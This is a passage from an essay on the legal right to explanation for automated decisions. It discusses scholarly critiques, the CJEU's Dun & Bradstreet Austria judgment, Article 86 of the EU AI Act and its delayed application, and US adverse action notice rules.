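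Checking the stated reason is enough for some decisions but not for others. If a benefits office refuses a claim because the claimant's savings exceed the legal limit, a reviewer can compare the savings with the limit to see whether the refusal was correct. In a discrimination case, the stated reason may be a good one but not the real one. A bank could cite a woman's debts as its reason for refusing her while approving men with the same debts. A Turing test would not catch this, because a system could pass it by giving the convincing explanations that Wasserman Rozen and colleagues feared. The reviewer would need to run the application again with the gender changed, or compare it with applications from similar men.

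### Simpler models and justifications

Edwards and Veale argued in 2017 that a right to explanation could distract from better remedies, since most people lack the time and expertise to use it. They put more hope in requiring companies to assess their systems in advance and have them certified.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, objected to post-hoc explanations in particular. Many explanation methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the black box, and then describe that model instead. If the imitation were perfect, the black box would be unnecessary, so the imitation must be wrong somewhere, and the explanation may describe a model that did not make the decision. Babic and Cohen called such methods "insincere-by-design" and argued that their explanations often cannot guide a person's plans, reveal the actual reasons or support a judgement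 of blame.

Babic and Cohen preferred interpretable models, which are simple enough for an ordinary person to see how each input affects the result. Applicant A, for example, could read the invented lender's formula and see that her missed payment lowered her score by 15 points, without anyone building an imitation of the formula. Babic and Cohen admitted that an interpretable model is sometimes less accurate, but thought it better to face that loss of accuracy openly than to pretend that post-hoc explanation avoids it.

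Their criticism applies to the readable rule tested earlier, "approved if and only if no payment was missed", which failed to match the lender's decision in two of 18 cases. It applies much less to resubmitting an application with one fact changed, because that test uses the lender's own system rather than an imitation of it.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) goes further, arguing that people affected by automated decisions need a right to justification more than a right to explanation. The argument rests on a distinction between the reason that moved someone to act and a reason that makes the act right. Suppose an algorithm places a patient called Tom low on the waiting list for a kidney. The hospital may be unable to explain why the algorithm put him there, but it can still ask whether his place is defensible, given how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the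 transplant is to succeed, and whether race played any part.

Babic and colleagues compared this to an appeal, where the judge generally considers whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not whether the trial judge privately favours the police. They conceded an exception for a judge who took a bribe, and discrimination is a similar case. When a borrower alleges that a bank refused her a loan because of her race, the dispute is about the bank's real reason, and showing that the refusal was defensible on other grounds does not settle it.

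A justification can also fail to reveal a simple mistake. Suppose the missed payment on Applicant A's record belongs to someone else with the same name. The lender could justify counting missed payments by giving good evidence that they predict default, and Applicant A would not discover the error. If the lender told her that the missed payment was the reason for its decision, she could correct the record.

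Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, avoids this problem for credit scoring by arguing that the right to explanation should include a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. Górski argues that technical explanations often give consumers nothing they can use. Suppose a lender tells a 55-year-old man that his age contributed 40% to the decision to refuse him credit. He knows that his age counted against him, but not whether the lender was legally entitled to consider it. A justification would also give him the lender's legal grounds, which he could then dispute.

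In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) suggested that the justification of a whole system might contain the goal it serves, a measure of how far it achieves that goal, and the supporting evidence. A lender could publish this once for all its applicants. They could use it to judge whether the lender should be using the system, but a rejected applicant would not learn from it why the system refused her.

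### Statistics and proofs

Doshi-Velez and colleagues considered two alternatives to explanation. One is statistical evidence of how a system performs over many cases. A hospital might show that a diagnostic tool reduces deaths, or a regulator might show that a lender approves men more often than women with similar finances. Such evidence is suitable when people agree on what counts as a bad outcome and can wait for enough bad outcomes to measure. But it cannot establish blame or innocence in a particular case.

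Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the same incomes and payment records apply to the invented lender, which approves 600 men and 500 women. At the men's rate, another 100 women would have got loans. The figures are strong evidence of a problem, but they do not show which 100 of the 500 refused women those would have been.

Explanation can help find them. If the cause is the women's shorter credit histories, as in the earlier example, an examiner could add a year to each refused woman's history and run her application again. The extra 5 points would be enough for those who had scored at least 45 to get the loan. The statistics reveal the pattern and the reruns show whom it affected, but whether the lender was entitled to count credit history is a separate question of justification.

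Doshi-Velez and colleagues accepted that society might choose to use a system that cannot explain its decisions, and only monitor the results, if it made fewer errors overall. The monitoring would have to check that the errors did not fall mainly on protected groups or repeatedly on the same person, but a patient whom the system misdiagnosed would still not know why.

The other alternative is a theoretical guarantee, a mathematical proof that a system always behaves in a certain way. People trust encryption on this basis, and a lottery is fair if its procedure is fair, even though nobody can explain why a particular number won. Unlike statistics, a proof covers every decision. One can prove from the invented lender's formula that a higher income never lowers a score, so Applicant A can be sure that a raise would not count against her.

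However, a proof covers only what someone has stated precisely. It would not show that Applicant A's records were correct, or that the lender was right to count credit history. To prove the system fair, someone would first have to define fairness mathematically, and Zerilli and colleagues cite research showing that common definitions conflict. A lender could prove its system fair under one definition while a refused applicant showed it was unfair under another.

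## What explanations does the law now require, and did the paper shape it?

While scholars argued over whether AI should meet the same standard of explanation as humans, courts and legislatures were deciding what companies must tell people about automated decisions. In the European Union and the United States, someone refused a loan can now often demand reasons without evidence of a mistake.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

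In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), took up the dispute over what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved". A mobile operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

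The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK how it had assessed her. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from adding to what it had already told her. That was little more than her score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let her understand how her score was produced. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so because it considered that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing more.

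CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court noticed a worse problem. The score that Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed showed very good credit, yet the assessment used by the phone operator had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The explanation seemed to describe some other calculation. The court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company had to disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
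- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her on each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, as when a system treats everyone in an age band alike

So that CK could check these answers, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much.

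### What the court decided

On 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK's first victory, the CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and the result it produced for them. The judges reasoned mainly from the law's purpose, since nobody can effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. They also relied on Recital 71, a non-binding passage that Wachter and colleagues had thought too weak to create a right. The outcome favours Selbst and Powles, who had based the right on the same group of articles.

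The judgment also supersedes the narrow reading of the GDPR that Doshi-Velez and colleagues accepted. The right still covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. This helps explain why the duty fell on Dun & Bradstreet, although the phone operator refused the contract.

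The group's idea of what an explanation is fits the judgment better. The CJEU held that a company cannot satisfy the right by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Doshi-Velez and colleagues had also separated explanation from transparency, though partly to protect trade secrets, whereas the court was concerned with whether the person could understand the answer. A company must still provide an explanation when its system is complex.

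But the law requires a broader explanation than the group's. It must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, which includes some account of how the system works. The invented lender would have to tell Applicant A which of her data it used, how it used them, and why her score was too low.

The CJEU added that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the lender could tell Applicant A that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. "Accountability of AI Under the Law" poses the same question of whether changing a factor would have changed the decision. The CJEU allowed this form of explanation but did not require it, so a lender may still be able to choose a less useful one.

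The judgment does less to ensure that an explanation is true. Dun & Bradstreet must explain the method "actually applied", including why its favourable score differed from the assessment behind the refusal. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would check the explanation for counterfactual faithfulness by changing CK's data and rerunning her case. The CJEU gave CK no right to run that test and did not adopt the expert's list of other scores.

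The authorities therefore do most of the checking. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Doshi-Velez and colleagues had hoped to avoid most of these conflicts by testing systems from outside. Disclosure to an authority or court is useful where that fails, such as when several explanations together would reveal a lender's formula.

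### When a person decides with a machine's help

The GDPR right does not apply when a loan officer looks at a computer's score and then makes up her own mind. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, can apply in that case. It covers decisions based on the output of a "high-risk" system listed in Annex III, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness are high-risk. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Article 86 right excludes safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the water supply, and other EU or national laws can restrict it.

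The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation, so a refused loan applicant would ask the bank and not its software supplier. She is entitled to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She does not have to show that anything went wrong. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, notes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already provides the explanation.

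Explaining the system's role requires knowing how much the loan officer relied on its score, which the model of Doshi-Velez and colleagues leaves out. An examiner can rerun the software to find out what produced a low score, but the officer might have refused the applicant anyway. The bank would have to ask her, and her answer would be open to doubt because people may not explain their own decisions accurately.

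Article 86 also leaves much of what an explanation must contain unspecified. BEUC wants official guidelines under which deployers would give explanations without being asked and justify any refusal. It argues that the CJEU's reading of "meaningful information" should also apply to Article 86, which is a sensible starting point because both rights are meant to help people contest decisions.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. Sozialministerium (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave that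 date before the amendment, and Steptoe reads the amendment as keeping the original dates for obligations it does not mention. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not settle the question, because it lists most rules under August 2026 and the rules for Annex III systems under December 2027 without naming Article 86.

Two other provisions make the right much weaker in practice. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among the postponed ones. Under Article 111, which the European Union also amended, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules begin only if their design later changes significantly. For credit-scoring systems, those rules begin in December 2027. A private lender using such a system before then therefore has a good argument that it owes nobody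 an Article 86 explanation until that date, and none afterwards unless it changes the design significantly. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so much may depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The 2026 regulation did not amend the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The Commission had put its proposed changes to Article 22 in a separate bill.

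The amendment does address another problem that Doshi-Velez and colleagues raised. They argued that designers need to collect protected information, such as race, to find out whether a system is using a proxy for it, and that the law should forbid any other use. A new Article 4a lets companies process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if no other data would do. Companies must restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The article permits such checks more widely than before but creates no new duty to carry them out.

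### The American notice

Applicants refused credit in the United States have had a right to know why since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must either give a refused applicant its reasons in an adverse action notice or tell her that she can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, telling her only that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

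The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied this rule to complex algorithms in a May 2022 circular. In its announcement, the bureau confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on such models (CFPB, 2022). The law firm Cooley explained in *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) that using a model may break the law if it is so complex that the lender cannot state why it refused someone. Doshi-Velez and colleagues had also wanted to deny companies this "free pass", but the bureau based its position on a statute four decades older than their paper.

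The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) states that lenders may not pick reasons from the checklist on the bureau's sample form if those reasons don't accurately describe the real ones. The problem matters more for AI, because a model may rely on facts about a person's spending that no standard checklist includes.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. It said in the Federal Register (2025) that it would keep guidance only if it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The notice covers only guidance, so lenders must still give refused applicants reasons under the Act and Regulation B, though applicants can be less confident that the bureau will enforce this duty. NCLC (2025), a guide from the National Consumer Law Center, explains how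 lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

Although Doshi-Velez and colleagues repeatedly used loans as an example, their survey of US law does not mention these notices. The notices support their recommendation to hold AI to the human standard, since the same duty applies whether a loan officer or a machine makes the decision. But the notices also contradict part of their reasoning. The group thought that the law requires an explanation only when there is some reason to suspect an error, while a lender owes this one simply because it refused the loan.

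An adverse action notice can also be less informative than the explanations the group had in mind. It identifies the main factors, but the official commentary on Regulation B does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The invented lender could tell Applicant B that its reasons were "income" and "length of credit history" without telling her how much more of either would have got her the loan.

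Some states have adopted explanation requirements that go beyond credit. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required companies to state the principal reasons for adverse decisions in areas such as jobs and housing, and how much an AI system had contributed. It also let people correct wrong data and appeal. The legislature postponed the law's start in 2025, while businesses pressed for a rewrite. California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 that let people ask how an automated system used their data to reach a significant decision about them. The rules gave companies until January 2027 to comply.

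### Reasons without suspicion

The main laws differ from the human standard in when they require an explanation and in whether they treat people and machines alike:

| Rule | What triggers the duty | What the person learns | Same duty if a human decides alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human standard (2017) | Whatever would trigger it for a human, usually some sign of error | How particular factors affected the decision | Yes |
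| GDPR, Article 15 | A fully automated decision with significant effects | How the system used her data, and why it reached its result | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit or similar adverse action | The principal reasons | Yes |

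Letting people ask for an explanation without first showing grounds for suspicion helps those who cannot see the company's files, which hold most evidence of an error. CK could point out that her good score contradicted her refusal only because the company had already disclosed the score. If she had needed evidence before she could ask, she might never have found any.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues worried about the burden of explaining everything, but these laws avoid most of it by covering only decisions with serious effects, or only credit decisions. Lenders still face a real burden because they must be ready to explain every refusal, including the many that nobody would have disputed.

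The two European rights also require more explanation for automated decisions than for human ones. If a shop assistant had turned CK away on a hunch, the phone operator would ordinarily not have had to give her reasons. Under the provisional rule proposed by Doshi-Velez and colleagues, which holds AI to the human standard, it would not have had to explain an automated refusal either. EU law departs from that rule, but this is consistent with their expectation that the duties of people and machines would eventually diverge.

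### The evidence of influence

The similarities between these laws and the paper are not evidence that lawmakers or judges used it. The American notices and the GDPR are older than the paper. In its judgment, the CJEU relied on the text of the GDPR, its own earlier decisions, the opinion of its Advocate General and guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities. It did not cite the paper. The authorities first adopted those guidelines on 3 October 2017, a month before the paper appeared, and revised them in February 2018.

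The court's remark about how different data would have changed the result is the closest match to the paper, but the idea was not Doshi-Velez and colleagues' alone. They cited Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who had proposed counterfactual explanations in a separate 2017 paper.

Article 86 has a different documented history. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the Commission's first proposal for the AI Act contained no individual rights, but the version that the European Parliament approved in March 2024 did. BEUC takes credit for calling for the right during the negotiations. It has an interest in doing so, but it can point to its own 2023 publication. BEUC's 2026 paper cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski on the right to explanation, but not the Harvard group.

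The lack of citations to the paper is weak evidence that it had no influence, because EU laws and judgments rarely cite scholarship, and officials can pick up ideas from advisers or conferences without recording the source. Doshi-Velez's lab received a $135,000 grant in August 2018, but it supported research and does not show that any lawmaker adopted the paper's proposal.

The content of the laws gives little sign that "Accountability of AI Under the Law" shaped them. Neither European right follows the paper's standard, which is that AI should have to explain its decisions much as humans do, and the American notices followed that standard long before the paper proposed it.
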